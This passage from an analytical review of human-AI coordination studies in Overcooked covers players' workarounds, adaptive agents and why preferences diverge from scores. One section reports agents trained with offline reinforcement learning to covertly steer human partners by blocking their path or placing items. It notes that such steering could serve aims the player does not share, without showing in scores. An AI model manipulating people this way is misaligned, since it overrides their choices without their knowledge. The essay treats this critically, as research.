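In Counter Circuit, both agents scored higher with people than with the proxy. FCP's score rose from 95.9 to 127.7, and HSP's from 107.4 to 158.0. HSP's lead grew from about 12 percent of FCP's score to about 24 percent, so the general rise in scores doesn't alone explain the larger lead.

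A likely reason is that players learn to use an agent's strengths as well as avoid its weaknesses. A player who discovered that HSP passed onions over the counter could switch to that faster plan, while a player with FCP could only learn to carry the onions round the loop. The proxy couldn't learn this way, and its weak play in this kitchen may have given HSP few chances to pass onions.

In Asymmetric Advantages, either cook can do the whole job, so a player has more ways to make up for what the agent leaves undone. That would help FCP teams catch up. The two results could therefore both come from human learning, but this explanation comes after the fact, and several other differences between the proxy games and the human games could have produced them:

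- People had practice, both in the free play and in the scored games, and most were beginners who may have been learning the controls as well as the agents.
- The agents were slower with people, so points in the two sets of games aren't on quite the same scale.
- Scores may have reached a ceiling. Yu and colleagues say that teams in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring had reached the highest possible rewards. If so, any difference between the agents would disappear however little the players had learned.

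The highest score possible in the games with people is uncertain. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP averaged 396 points with a script that only filled pots, compared with 336 to 339 for HSP and FCP in the first position with people. The scripted games used the other starting position and ran at full speed, so the limit may have been lower in the games with people, but the similar scores of HSP and FCP alone don't show that.

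Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Only 12 people played in each kitchen, and the scores in Asymmetric Advantages had standard deviations of about 36 to 38 points, so a real lead of 17.5 points could easily fail to show up. The lead of 30.3 points in Counter Circuit is harder to attribute to chance, and Yu and colleagues report that HSP was significantly better there.

### How exposure can change which agent looks better

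Suppose an agent's habit makes the team deliver three fewer soups per episode until the player learns to work around it, which takes two episodes. After that, the habit no longer reduces the team's deliveries. Over eight episodes, the team delivers six fewer soups, an average of 0.75 per episode.

More generally, suppose the habit costs c soups in each of the first k episodes, and the workaround costs w soups in each episode after that. The average loss over n episodes, where n is at least k, is:

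[ck + w(n − k)] / n

The longer the player stays with the agent, the closer this gets to w. A proxy never learns, so it would lose c soups in every episode. If people learn, the difference between results with people and results with a proxy should therefore grow as they play more episodes with the agent.

Now compare this agent with a slower one that has no awkward habits but costs the team one soup in every episode.

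| Episodes with each agent | Average loss with the awkward agent | Average loss with the slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1 |

With one or two episodes per agent, the slow agent leads the awkward agent by two soups. They tie at six episodes, and the awkward agent leads after that. Two careful studies could therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders just because one ran more episodes.

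Workarounds usually have some drawback, such as a longer walk. If this one loses half a soup per episode, the average loss over eight episodes is 1.125 soups per episode, and the awkward agent doesn't come out ahead until after the tenth episode. With a habit that players can't work around, they would lose three soups in every episode.

The average over eight episodes also combines two different situations, because the player loses three soups in each of the first two episodes and none in the rest. Someone choosing an agent for a single shift should care about the result of the first episode, while someone choosing a long-term partner should care about the result of the last. Researchers can show both by publishing the score for each episode.

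### Learning the game and learning the agent

Even a clear rise in score doesn't show that players have learned anything about their partner. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), people's performance improved with the number of trials, but about half the players (49.5 percent) considered themselves new to *Overcooked*, and 17.9 percent were new to video games. Such players can improve by learning the keys, the recipe and the map before they learn anything about the agent's habits.

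Practice before the main games helps with this, but it doesn't guarantee that players have stopped improving at the game by the time the main episodes begin. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, players practiced alone, so they learned the controls and the map but not how to share the space. Players in *NestRL* first had a practice episode and ten episodes with rule-based agents, so they had also dealt with a moving partner.

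Randomising the order of the agents makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show how much of a player's improvement comes from having played with a particular agent before.

McDonald and Gonzalez can't separate learning the game from learning the partner, because each player had only one partner. By the start of episode 12, everyone had played 11 episodes, all with that partner. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, players had up to 20 episodes but never played with the same agent twice on the same layout, so any rise in scores over the session would mostly reflect practice at the game, along with any general lessons about how these agents behave.

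Researchers could measure both by randomly assigning people to three groups and giving every group the same agent, A, for a final test episode. The scores below are made up.

| Group | Before the test | Soups with agent A in the test |
|---|---|---|
| New players | Tutorial only | 4 |
| Players with other partners | Eight episodes with a variety of other agents | 6 |
| Players with the same partner | Eight episodes with agent A | 8 |

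The kitchen and agent A should stay the same throughout. Players who practised with other agents deliver two more soups than new players. This difference measures what they learned about the game and about working with agents in general. Players who practised with agent A deliver another two, which measures the advantage of knowing that agent.

The other agents need to have different habits from one another. If they all walked clockwise and agent A walked anticlockwise, players who had practised with them would expect agent A to walk clockwise too. The gap between the experienced groups would then reflect the difficulty of unlearning a habit as well as the benefit of knowing agent A. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with another test agent, since some agents are probably much easier to learn than others.

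A few more episodes after the test would show how long the advantage lasts. If players who had practised with other agents caught up after one episode, agent A's habits would be easy to learn, and a short study would give a reasonable idea of how well people could work with it. If they took five episodes, most of the studies in the exposure table would be too short for that.

Researchers might be able to start with data from the study by Yu and colleagues, in which each player had 24 scored games with four agents. If the order of the agents varied, some players would have had their first scored game with HSP in game 13, while others were already on their fourth or fifth with it. Both groups would have had 12 scored games of practice by then, so higher scores in the second group would be evidence that knowing the agent helps. However, everyone had already met all four agents in free play,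 which would probably make the difference smaller than if the first group had never met HSP.

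## What changes when the agent adapts to the player or steers them?

A workaround depends on the agent doing the same thing next time. If the agent has learned to step aside, a player who still walks around it wastes steps.

All the agents in this section finished training before people played with them, so their networks no longer change. But an agent that receives a record of recent play along with the current state can still act differently in the same state, depending on that record, while a memoryless agent can't adapt in this way.

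| Type of agent | What it uses besides the current state | Does a learned workaround stay valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts within an episode | Play so far in this episode | Usually, if the player starts each episode in the same way |
| Carries information between episodes | Play from earlier episodes too | Not necessarily, because earlier games affect what the agent does |
| Steers the player | Some grasp, learned in training, of how partners respond to its actions | Only while it suits the agent's objective |

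An agent can belong in more than one row. One that steers the player may also remember earlier episodes, for example.

### Reacting within an episode

Suppose an agent pushes forward for three steps and then backs off if nobody has moved. Yielding at the first collision works in every episode, because the agent starts each one with an empty memory. But a player who always yields this early never finds out that the agent would have backed off, so the workaround may be unnecessary.

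*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, an agent that explicitly estimates what type of partner it has. The researchers recorded games between artificial agents and trained a network to produce summaries of stretches of play that predicted the next few actions. They grouped similar summaries into types and trained the agent to play well with partners of each type. During a game, TALENTS compares each type's predictions with what the player does and gives more weight to the types whose predictions were accurate.

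Players can change jobs halfway through a game, so the agent's belief about a player's type mustn't become too fixed. TALENTS uses a method called fixed share, which moves a little belief from each type to the others after every update.

Suppose there are two types of player, one that fills pots and one that delivers, and each is three times as likely as the other to take its own kind of action. After 20 steps of filling pots, ordinary updating puts the odds in favor of the pot-filling type at about 3.5 billion to one, and the player would have to deliver for another 20 steps to bring them back to even. If fixed share instead moves 5 percent of the belief in each type to the other at every step, belief in the pot-filling type levels off at about 93 percent. Three steps of delivering are then enough to make the delivering type more likely.

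An agent this responsive may also respond to the workaround. A player who waits in a corner until the agent has passed could look like a partner who does very little, and the agent might take over more of the cooking. This is a guess, since the researchers did not observe it.

Researchers tested TALENTS in a harder kitchen, with three cooking stations, two recipes, timed orders and bonuses for fast deliveries. They reported that it outperformed existing agents with new human partners. Each player played only one game, so the study can't show whether a workaround would still help in the next one.

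### Remembering earlier episodes

*CooT* describes an agent of the same name that keeps a record of the last five games. Its training data came from 36 pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent had a private reward, as in HSP, and the other had trained to be its best partner. CooT learned to predict, from five of a pair's games, what the best partner would do in a new situation. It uses its recent games with a person in the same way.

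The record is empty in the first episode. In the eighth, it holds episodes 3 to 7, so if a player changed their approach in episode 6, only two of the five recorded episodes would show it. The agent may therefore respond several episodes late, when the player no longer connects its response to the change.

The researchers measured this delay by suddenly replacing one artificial partner with another. One partner tended to keep moving, one tended to stand still and one avoided picking up dishes. CooT took one to six episodes, 3.67 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. A longer memory might lower scores. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 41.1 points with a five-episode record and 36.0 with a seven-episode one, which the researchers attribute to outdated information.

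In the human study, 36 people played in Coordination Ring with CooT, MEP, HSP and BC, for eight episodes of about 40 seconds each. The order was random, and players could tell the agents apart only by colour. BC here is a memoryless network that imitated the same kind of best partners that CooT learned from.

| Agent | Points | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Players who chose it as best |
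|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT's lead over MEP is about half a soup per episode, but it is hard to say how much of that came from remembering earlier episodes. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether teams improved between the first episode, when CooT had no record to use, and the eighth.

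With artificial partners in the same kitchen, CooT averaged 38.3 points over 50 episodes, slightly less than MEP (40.3) and HSP (41.1). The artificial partners didn't learn, so CooT's advantage with people may have come partly from people finding it easier to work with. The artificial partners may also just be poor stand-ins for people.

### When both partners adapt

Two cooks who both adapt to each other can repeatedly fail to coordinate. Suppose they walk around the ring in opposite directions and collide. If each copies the other's direction in the next episode, they swap directions and collide again.

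If two cooks have mismatched directions and each independently switches with probability q, the chance that they match next time is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. If one always stays and the other always switches, they match immediately. A player can learn to work around a stubborn agent because its behavior is predictable, but an agent that adapts at the wrong moment can take away that predictability.

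*NestRL* tries to avoid this problem by training agents in levels. Level-0 agents follow fixed, hand-designed strategies. Level-1 agents learn to adapt to them, then stop learning. The level-2 agent, which people play with, trains with the level-1 agents.

Each of the kitchen's three possible recipes needs one ingredient from each cook, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking. Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5 percent of the episodes in which a dish was plated. The level-2 agent learned to go first when paired with adaptive partners it hadn't met. When it did, the partner's first ingredient matched its recipe 84 percent of the time.

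This is already a mild form of steering, because the level-2 agent learned that its partner would follow. By contrast, the agents trained only with fixed partners succeeded in about 95 percent of episodes with such partners, but in only 35 to 56 percent with adaptive ones. Learning to adapt to a fixed partner evidently doesn't teach an agent to deal with one who is also adapting.

In a variation where some partners could make only certain recipes, the level-2 agent sometimes picked up an ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted. With a partner that did nothing, it held the ingredient for a median of 37 steps. A person could easily think the agent was stuck.

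The researchers then had 25 people play with NestRL and with PACE, another agent that adapts to its partner. Each person played two rounds of five episodes with each agent. NestRL teams delivered the dish in 199 of 250 episodes (79.6 percent), and PACE teams in 130 of 250 (52.0 percent), a significant difference (p = .024). NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed about the same, and these slopes differed significantly (p = .008).

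Players rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it as more proactive (4.24 against 2.92), but that difference wasn't significant (p = .071), which is a little surprising for an agent that had learned to lead. They felt less rushed with it (4.92 against 6.64).

The researchers attribute the rising success rate to the agent adapting to the player. But players may also have learned which recipe NestRL tended to start and fetched the matching ingredient. NestRL commits to a recipe early, which makes it easy to follow, and the artificial partners did follow it. Players simply getting better at the game is a less likely explanation, because the same people played with both agents in a counterbalanced order.

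The instructions may have limited how much players learned. Players were told to expect a different AI partner in each of the four main rounds, but each agent played in two of them. A player who had worked out NestRL's routine in one round had no obvious reason to use that knowledge in another.

The comparison also doesn't show that NestRL's design is better than PACE's, because the human study used PACE as originally trained. When the researchers gave PACE the same nested training as NestRL, it succeeded in 83 percent of simulated episodes with adaptive partners, compared with 82 percent for NestRL.

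### Can players tell when an agent is learning from them?

Players readily believe an agent is learning from them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, 80 people played 60-second games with agents trained in different ways. Some of the agents had trained with partners produced by GAMMA, a generative model that learns from recorded games and creates new partners with a wider range of styles. One participant started leaving onions on the counter to save time, noticed the agent doing the same, and found it interesting that "it learned about my behavior".

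The agent had a memory, and its training partners played in many different ways, so it may have learned to recognise someone who passes onions. Or it may have put onions on the counter with everyone, and this player only noticed after trying it themselves. Researchers could check by comparing how often the agent puts onions on the counter with players who pass onions and with players who don't.

The *CooT* study gives a better idea of how often players see learning that isn't there. With help from a language model, the researchers counted how many of the 144 comments explicitly described an agent adapting. There were nine for CooT, five for HSP, four for MEP and three for BC. One participant wrote of BC, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast," although BC had no memory and couldn't have learned anything about the players.

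CooT got three times as many comments describing it as adapting as BC did. This may reflect real adaptation, but the numbers are small. Eight people described only CooT as adapting, and two described only BC that way (sign test, p of about .11).

The adaptivity ratings aren't much help either. They rank the four agents in the same order as the collaboration ratings, and MEP, which the researchers use as a non-adaptive comparison, scored only 0.2 below CooT. Players may have been rating how well the agent suited them, whether or not it had adapted to them.

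People also described BC as getting worse. One participant said BC helped with serving at first but later blocked the way and did nothing. The agent was the same in every episode, so the player may have changed, or the pair may have reached situations that BC handled badly.

Unfamiliar situations can also explain why an agent seems erratic. In the GAMMA study, players described the ordinary FCP agent as illogical and "inconsistent". The researchers suggest that the agent made errors because people did things that hadn't come up in its training. Suppose a player leaves three onions in places where onions never appeared during training, and the agent starts carrying them back and forth. The player tries something else, which creates another unfamiliar situation and a different error. The agent's policy hasn't changed, but the player sees no pattern to work around.

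In that case, it might help to stop experimenting and clear the counters so that the kitchen looks more like the ones the agent trained in. This workaround is odd because the player accommodates the agent's training without knowing what it included.

### Blocking people on purpose

An agent can also learn to change what its partner does. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this using only recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing data, without new games, to estimate how much reward each action leads to.

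The agent can learn to influence its partner even if the recordings contain no successful examples of influence. In one game, a person might change their mind and put a plate down on the counter. In another, a person might notice a plate nearby, pick it up and serve a soup. By linking the two, the agent can learn that putting a plate near its partner leads the partner to serve soup.

In one experiment, soups in Asymmetric Advantages were worth double if the human player delivered them. The agent put a plate near the player and left to get more ingredients, and the player dropped an onion to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this tactic didn't appear in the recordings.

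In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double in Counter Circuit and an open version of Asymmetric Advantages. The agent used the previous few moments of play to estimate the player's current strategy. In one game in the open kitchen, the player headed for the onions and the agent stood in the way. When the player turned towards the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

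To the player, this may look like the unintended blocking in the ring, where the agent also moves on once the player gives way. One way to tell them apart is to head for the onions again by another route. An agent that is steering the player should block that route too, while one that blocked the player unintentionally should carry on with its task.

Ten people tested the agents, with 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and method. The influencing agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings. In the first experiment, they also scored higher than FCP. In the second, the agent that estimated the player's strategy scored higher than a version that had only a memory of recent play.

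As a control, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a script that always picked up onions and couldn't be influenced. All the agents scored about the same with it, so the best agent's lead with people probably didn't come from being better at the cooking task. That agent could still have been better at helping people who had already chosen tomatoes.

Their other evidence is weaker. Teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which the researchers take as a sign that coordination improved. But every game starts with empty pots, so a team that serves a soup every 35 steps delivers two in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, even if nobody changes how they play.

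The researchers also hoped that a player who had been blocked would keep choosing tomatoes after the blocking stopped. A clear test would be to let the player continue with a neutral partner and see which ingredient they picked up.

Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows something the player doesn't can coach them. But an agent that has the wrong objective, or misunderstands what the player values, will push them towards worse choices. Hong and colleagues give the example of recommender systems that lead people to waste time on social media, and say that agents need a proper sense of their own uncertainty.

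The tomato bonus benefited the team, so steering players towards it did little harm. The same method would work if the bonus were a mistake, or if it rewarded something only the agent's developer wanted. A player who took the easy way round a blocked path would then be doing what the developer wanted while thinking the workaround was their own idea. This might not show in the score or the player's comments, particularly if the agent blocked them only a few times.

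### How to find out who adapted

Suppose a player and an agent that can both adapt deliver 3 soups in their first episode and 8 in their ninth. These numbers and those in the table are made up.

| | Agent with no record of the player | Agent with a record of eight episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **New player** | 3 | 4 |
| **Player after eight episodes** | 5 | 8 |

An ordinary study observes only the scores of 3 and 8. The other two scores show how much each partner contributes to the rise of five soups. The player's learning alone adds two soups, and the agent's record alone adds one. The last two soups appear only when both partners have adapted, perhaps because the player has learned a routine that the agent has learned to support. If the score were 8 with the player's learning alone and 3 with the agent's record alone, the player's learning would account for the whole rise, but the study would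 observe the same two scores.

The most direct test is to freeze both the agent's network and its memory. The networks of CooT and NestRL were already frozen when people played with them, so researchers would still have to freeze the memory. With CooT, they could give one group the normal agent and another group a version whose memory is always empty. Any improvement in the second group would have to come from the players. If the first group improved more, the difference would come from the agent's memory, including any help it gave the players in learning.

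A second test is to swap the agent without telling the player, since players who expect a new partner may start testing it. After eight episodes, researchers could replace the agent with an identical copy that has no record of the player. A drop in the score would show that the record had been helping. If they instead used an agent with different habits, the first few seconds would show what the player had learned. For example, a player might still detour round the spot where the old agent used to wait, a workaround they no longer need. Researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

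Researchers could also bring the first agent back after the player has spent time with others. If the agent returns with an empty memory and the player immediately resumes the old workaround, the player has remembered it. To rule out general practice as the explanation, another group should meet a new agent at that point. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* used part of this design, since its players went through the same five agents twice, but any improvement in the second game with an agent could have come from practice with the other four.

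Finally, researchers could have an agent play eight episodes with one person and then pair it with someone new. This would supply the 4 in the table. It would also show whether the agent's adaptation is specific to one player, in which case the new player might do worse than with an agent that had no record of past play.

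## Why do players' preferences differ from their scores?

Players tend to prefer the agents they score well with. But they can make clearly more soups with one agent and only slightly prefer it, and sometimes they prefer an agent that brings in no more soup than its rival. The score only counts soups, so it doesn't reflect what players had to put up with to make them.

### Where preferences and scores part

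In the study by Strouse and colleagues, players delivered the most soups with FCP and also preferred it to every other agent. The table gives t values, each of which is a difference divided by its standard error. A larger t value is stronger evidence that the difference is not due to chance.

| Comparison | Lead in deliveries (t) | Lead in preference (t) |
|---|---|---|
| FCP over self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
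| FCP over population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| FCP over the human-aware agent | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| FCP over FCP trained without past checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| Human-aware agent over population play | Not significant | 3.1 |

FCP's lead over the human-aware agent is beyond doubt in deliveries but only just significant in preference (p = .047).

Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data. With 114 people, 20 episodes each and five types of agent, there were about 456 episodes per type, but only about 114 direct choices between any two types. Four times as much data doubles the t value for a difference of the same size, so a preference t of 2.0 is roughly comparable to a delivery t of 4, which is still well below 7.8.

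Scores also vary by chance from episode to episode. At 10 cents a dish, the average bonus of $6.74 works out to between three and four dishes per episode, so an agent that is better on average can easily do worse in a single one-minute episode. A player who cared only about the number of dishes served would then reasonably choose the agent that is worse on average.

In the last row of the table, teams delivered about as many soups with the human-aware agent as with the population-play agent. If players had judged by soup alone, they should have split roughly evenly. Instead they preferred the human-aware agent (p = .003), and noise doesn't explain that preference. The evidence for it is at least as clear as the evidence that players preferred FCP to population play (p = .011), even though teams did deliver more soup with FCP than with population play.

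FCP teams scored at least as well as the others in every kitchen, but players sometimes preferred another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where each cook has a separate room. FCP's main advantage may be that it is less annoying to share a room with, which wouldn't help when the cooks can't bump into each other.

### The HSP study, kitchen by kitchen

Yu and colleagues had volunteers play freely with four agents, rank them, and then play for points. The table shows the average scores for the agent's two starting positions and which agent the volunteers preferred.

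| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 339.3, 321.3 | 329.7, 324.2 | 329.0, 318.8 | 336.0, 318.8 | HSP |
| Coordination Ring | 185.0, 180.7 | 193.3, 183.6 | 184.7, 176.8 | 185.5, 188.9 | MEP, then HSP |
| Counter Circuit | 127.7, 118.3 | 136.9, 134.5 | 112.6, 105.0 | 158.0, 155.2 | HSP |
| Distant Tomato | 351.3, 320.5 | 341.9, 313.9 | 327.1, 316.0 | 331.6, 305.9 | HSP |
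| Many Orders | 312.4, 321.3 | 322.0, 319.2 | 312.9, 334.2 | 384.3, 380.7 | HSP |

HSP's second score in Asymmetric Advantages is the one that looks like a copying error, so only its first is safe to use.

In Counter Circuit and Many Orders, volunteers preferred HSP and also scored higher with it. In Asymmetric Advantages, they strongly preferred HSP, although the scores we can rely on are about equal. In Coordination Ring, they ranked MEP above HSP, again with similar scores.

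Players' preferences and scores differ most in the Distant Tomato kitchen. Averaged over the two positions, HSP teams scored about 319 points, the lowest of the four AI partners and 17 below FCP. Yet the volunteers commonly agreed that HSP was the best partner. The gap in scores may be chance, but higher scores clearly don't explain why people preferred HSP.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between preferences and scores. During free play, volunteers could try to make tomato soup, which agents other than HSP tended to spoil. In the scored games, they could stick to onion soup, which every agent handled well. A volunteer could therefore rank HSP first based on free play and then score slightly more with FCP.

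Yu and colleagues treat players' feedback as a more fundamental measure than the score. They argue that a person may want to play in a way that earns fewer points, in which case the score undervalues a partner who helps them do it. This is reasonable if the agent's job is to assist the person, but if its job is to produce soup, it shouldn't go along with a slower recipe.

The rankings also rest on only 12 people per kitchen. To compare two agents, the researchers subtract the share of people who ranked the second higher from the share who ranked the first higher. If nine of the 12 favour HSP, the result is 9/12 − 3/12 = 0.5. Even a gap that large could be due to chance, because if everyone chose by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 15 percent of the time. With a 10 to 2 split, that falls to 4 percent.

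### Two studies with more survey questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial round, each person played one 200-step episode with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The agents were trained with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, Cross-Environment Cooperation and the researchers' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. For each method, the player got one of eight separately trained agents, so that a single lucky training run couldn't determine the method's result.

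After each episode, players used five-point scales to rate whether the agent:

- adapted to them;
- acted consistently;
- acted like a human;
- frequently got in their way;
- behaved in a frustrating way;
- was enjoyable to play with;
- coordinated well with them.

Co-Play scored significantly higher than every other agent. Players also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had all trained in the test kitchens and Co-Play had not, so familiarity with those kitchens can't explain its lead.

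Games with artificial partners give some support to the adaptability ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared how Co-Play acted in the same state when paired with partners at different stages of training. In one state in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the right-hand pot, which was closest. With a poorly trained one, it tended to complete the soup in the upper pot, so that at least one pot would be cooking. A beginner might well notice this help, though the comparison doesn't show that the agent gave it to the people in the study.

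When all the measures agree like this, it is hard to tell what players were responding to. An agent that blocks the way lowers the score and is also frustrating in itself, and a player who has just had a good game may rate everything generously. One way to separate these effects is to compare episodes in which teams delivered the same number of soups. If players still found Co-Play less frustrating than an agent they had scored equally well with, their ratings would reflect something besides the score.

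*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes a 130-person study that relied even more on opinions. Participants judged how well they understood the agent's intentions, how much it contributed and how well they worked together. Each person also compared COLE with one other randomly chosen agent on fluency, mutual understanding and personal preference. They clearly preferred COLE on several of these measures.

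The paper's main claim about scores is based on games COLE played with unfamiliar agents and a human proxy, not the games people judged. COLE is ahead in both preferences and scores, but this is weaker evidence that the two agree than a preference and a score from the same episode would be. A proxy can keep playing with a partner that a person would find tiresome. The study also provides little evidence about how the other agents compare with one another, because every participant compared COLE with another agent.

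### The effort of working around an agent

A workaround can keep the score from falling but make the game less enjoyable. Suppose a player delivers six soups with one agent without having to think about the agent, and six with another by watching it constantly and taking ten detours. If the player would give up one soup to avoid five detours, the second agent has to bring in two more soups for the player to like it as much as the first.

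This would explain why FCP's advantage in preference seemed less certain in kitchens with separate rooms, where players don't have to walk around each other. Comments from the study by Strouse and colleagues are consistent with this. One participant wrote that figuring out a strategy took quite some time with some partners but was "almost instant" with others. Two such partners could end a session with similar scores, particularly if the slow start meant only one fewer soup.

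The volunteers in Coordination Ring provide mixed evidence that people prefer agents that make way for them. They ranked HSP, the only agent that did so, above FCP and TrajDiv, although the three had similar scores. But they ranked MEP above HSP. Perhaps MEP was easier to work with in some other respect, or perhaps a few of the 12 volunteers simply liked it.

None of these studies measured effort directly. Researchers could estimate it from recorded games by counting detours, steps spent waiting and items put down because the agent was in the way. If effort affects preferences, these counts should help predict which agent a player prefers, even after accounting for the score.

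Players' preferences also differ from their scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with no movement, so the effort of getting past a partner can't be the whole explanation. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can exchange only a few kinds of hint. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with one agent and four with another. The team's final score only weakly predicted how people felt about the agent. The variety of the agent's actions, its success with other artificial partners and its choice of plainly good or bad moves predicted this better. Siu and colleagues suggest that training should discourage moves that a person would see as irrational, even when the score is fine.

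### Predictability and control

People often say they want a predictable teammate. In Overcooked, a player who knows the agent's next move can plan around it, so players might like predictable agents because the game goes better with them. Or they might like them because not knowing what a partner will do is unpleasant in itself.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) built an agent that can help separate these possibilities because players can set some of its habits. During training, the agent received private rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. The weight on each reward changed randomly from episode to episode, and the agent's input included the current weights.

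Suppose every delivery is worth 1 point to both cooks, and the weight on delivering is −1. The agent gets 0 points for delivering a soup itself, because it gains the shared point and loses a private one, but it gets 1 point if its partner delivers the soup. It therefore learns to leave deliveries to its partner whenever it sees that weight. With a weight of +1, its own deliveries are worth 2 points, so it tries to deliver soups itself. Players saw these weights as settings labelled "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage".

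In a first experiment, the controls were hidden and every weight was zero. Fifty-nine people played pairs of 45-second rounds, one with this agent and one with a self-play agent, and after each pair said which partner they preferred. Each person made ten choices, two in each of the five kitchens. This agent scored significantly higher in four kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it had neither advantage. On its own, this experiment suggests that people prefer the agent that scores better.

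The second experiment, with 116 people, tells a different story. Everyone played ten rounds in each of two kitchens:

- In three rounds, they chose the agent's settings for onions and for dishes.
- In three rounds, they could see the settings but not change them.
- In three rounds, they knew nothing about the settings.
- In the last round, they chose which of these three partners to have.

After each round, players rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves. The bottom row shows how much the ratings rose with each extra point scored.

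| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more point of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Showing people the agent's settings made it seem much more predictable but hardly more enjoyable, while letting them choose the settings made it clearly more enjoyable. When McDonald and Gonzalez compared the two conditions in which players could see the settings, predictability differed by only 0.01, but players found the partner 0.83 steps more enjoyable when they had chosen its settings. So predictability alone probably doesn't explain why people like a partner, and having a say in the settings seems to matter more.

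In this version of the game, each delivered dish is worth one point, so choosing the settings added roughly as much enjoyment as delivering 1.1 extra dishes (1.39 divided by 1.23). In the last round, players were also more likely to choose the controllable partner than either of the others, after adjusting for their scores with each.

Letting players choose their partner's settings has a drawback, though. Players enjoyed a partner more when they felt it had followed its settings, and this effect was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. A partner that doesn't follow its settings is evidently more annoying to players who chose them.

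The settings people chose are harder to interpret. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people give up points for predictability. But the same settings divide the work. An agent that handles only onions leaves the dishes to the player, who may just want a job of their own. Many players also can't have known which combination scored best, because they had only three rounds in each kitchen to try the controls.

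Adjusting for score also has limits. The experiment didn't hold scores equal, and players with the controls could pick settings that suited how they played. Some of their extra enjoyment may therefore come from a better match, and some from getting to choose.

An ordinary Overcooked agent has no such controls, so a player who wants a different division of labour has to work around the agent to get it. If the agent keeps filling pots, the player can take the dishes, and the team may score well. But the agent's training determined this split, and a player who would rather have filled pots may resent it even if it is efficient.

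### Having a real share in the work

Yu and colleagues slowed their agents down because people had disliked contributing so little when paired with a fast one. A fast partner helps the team deliver more soup, so their dislike suggests that they cared about more than the score.

Suppose a full-speed agent delivers 10 soups in an episode and the player delivers 1. After the researchers slow the agent down, it delivers 5 and the player delivers 4. The team delivers two fewer soups, but the player goes from doing very little to doing nearly half the work. Many people would probably call the second agent the better partner, and some would say they had played better with it.

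People may also be uncomfortable with a fast partner because an agent that moves several times before they can press a key is hard to anticipate and avoid. Slowing it down fixes this too, so we can't tell from the complaint how much people minded doing little and how much they minded being rushed. Yu and colleagues slowed all four agents by the same amount, so their results can't separate the two either. Researchers could separate them by keeping the agent's speed the same and varying only how many deliveries it leaves to the player.

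Not every player minded a fast partner. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that they had never laughed so much, that all the partners were fun, and that the pink one was probably the fastest. For a player like this, a partner's chaos may be much of the fun.

More direct evidence about contribution comes from another game. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 287 people who caught moving targets together with an artificial partner. Each target had a point value and disappeared once either player caught it. One agent ignored what the person was doing when it planned its route. Another planned the same way but left alone any target the person was already going to catch.

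The table shows how often people chose each agent when they had to pick one of two partners.

| | At most 5 targets at a time | At most 15 targets at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignored the person | 20% | 23% |
| Agent that left the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the agent that ignored the person, and only slightly lower with the considerate agent. With many targets, they scored slightly higher with the considerate agent, but the difference wasn't significant. People strongly preferred the considerate agent in both cases.

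Mayer and colleagues then looked at what predicted people's choice of agent. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, but neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect by itself. People also seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they were less likely to choose an agent that had caught targets they were already chasing.

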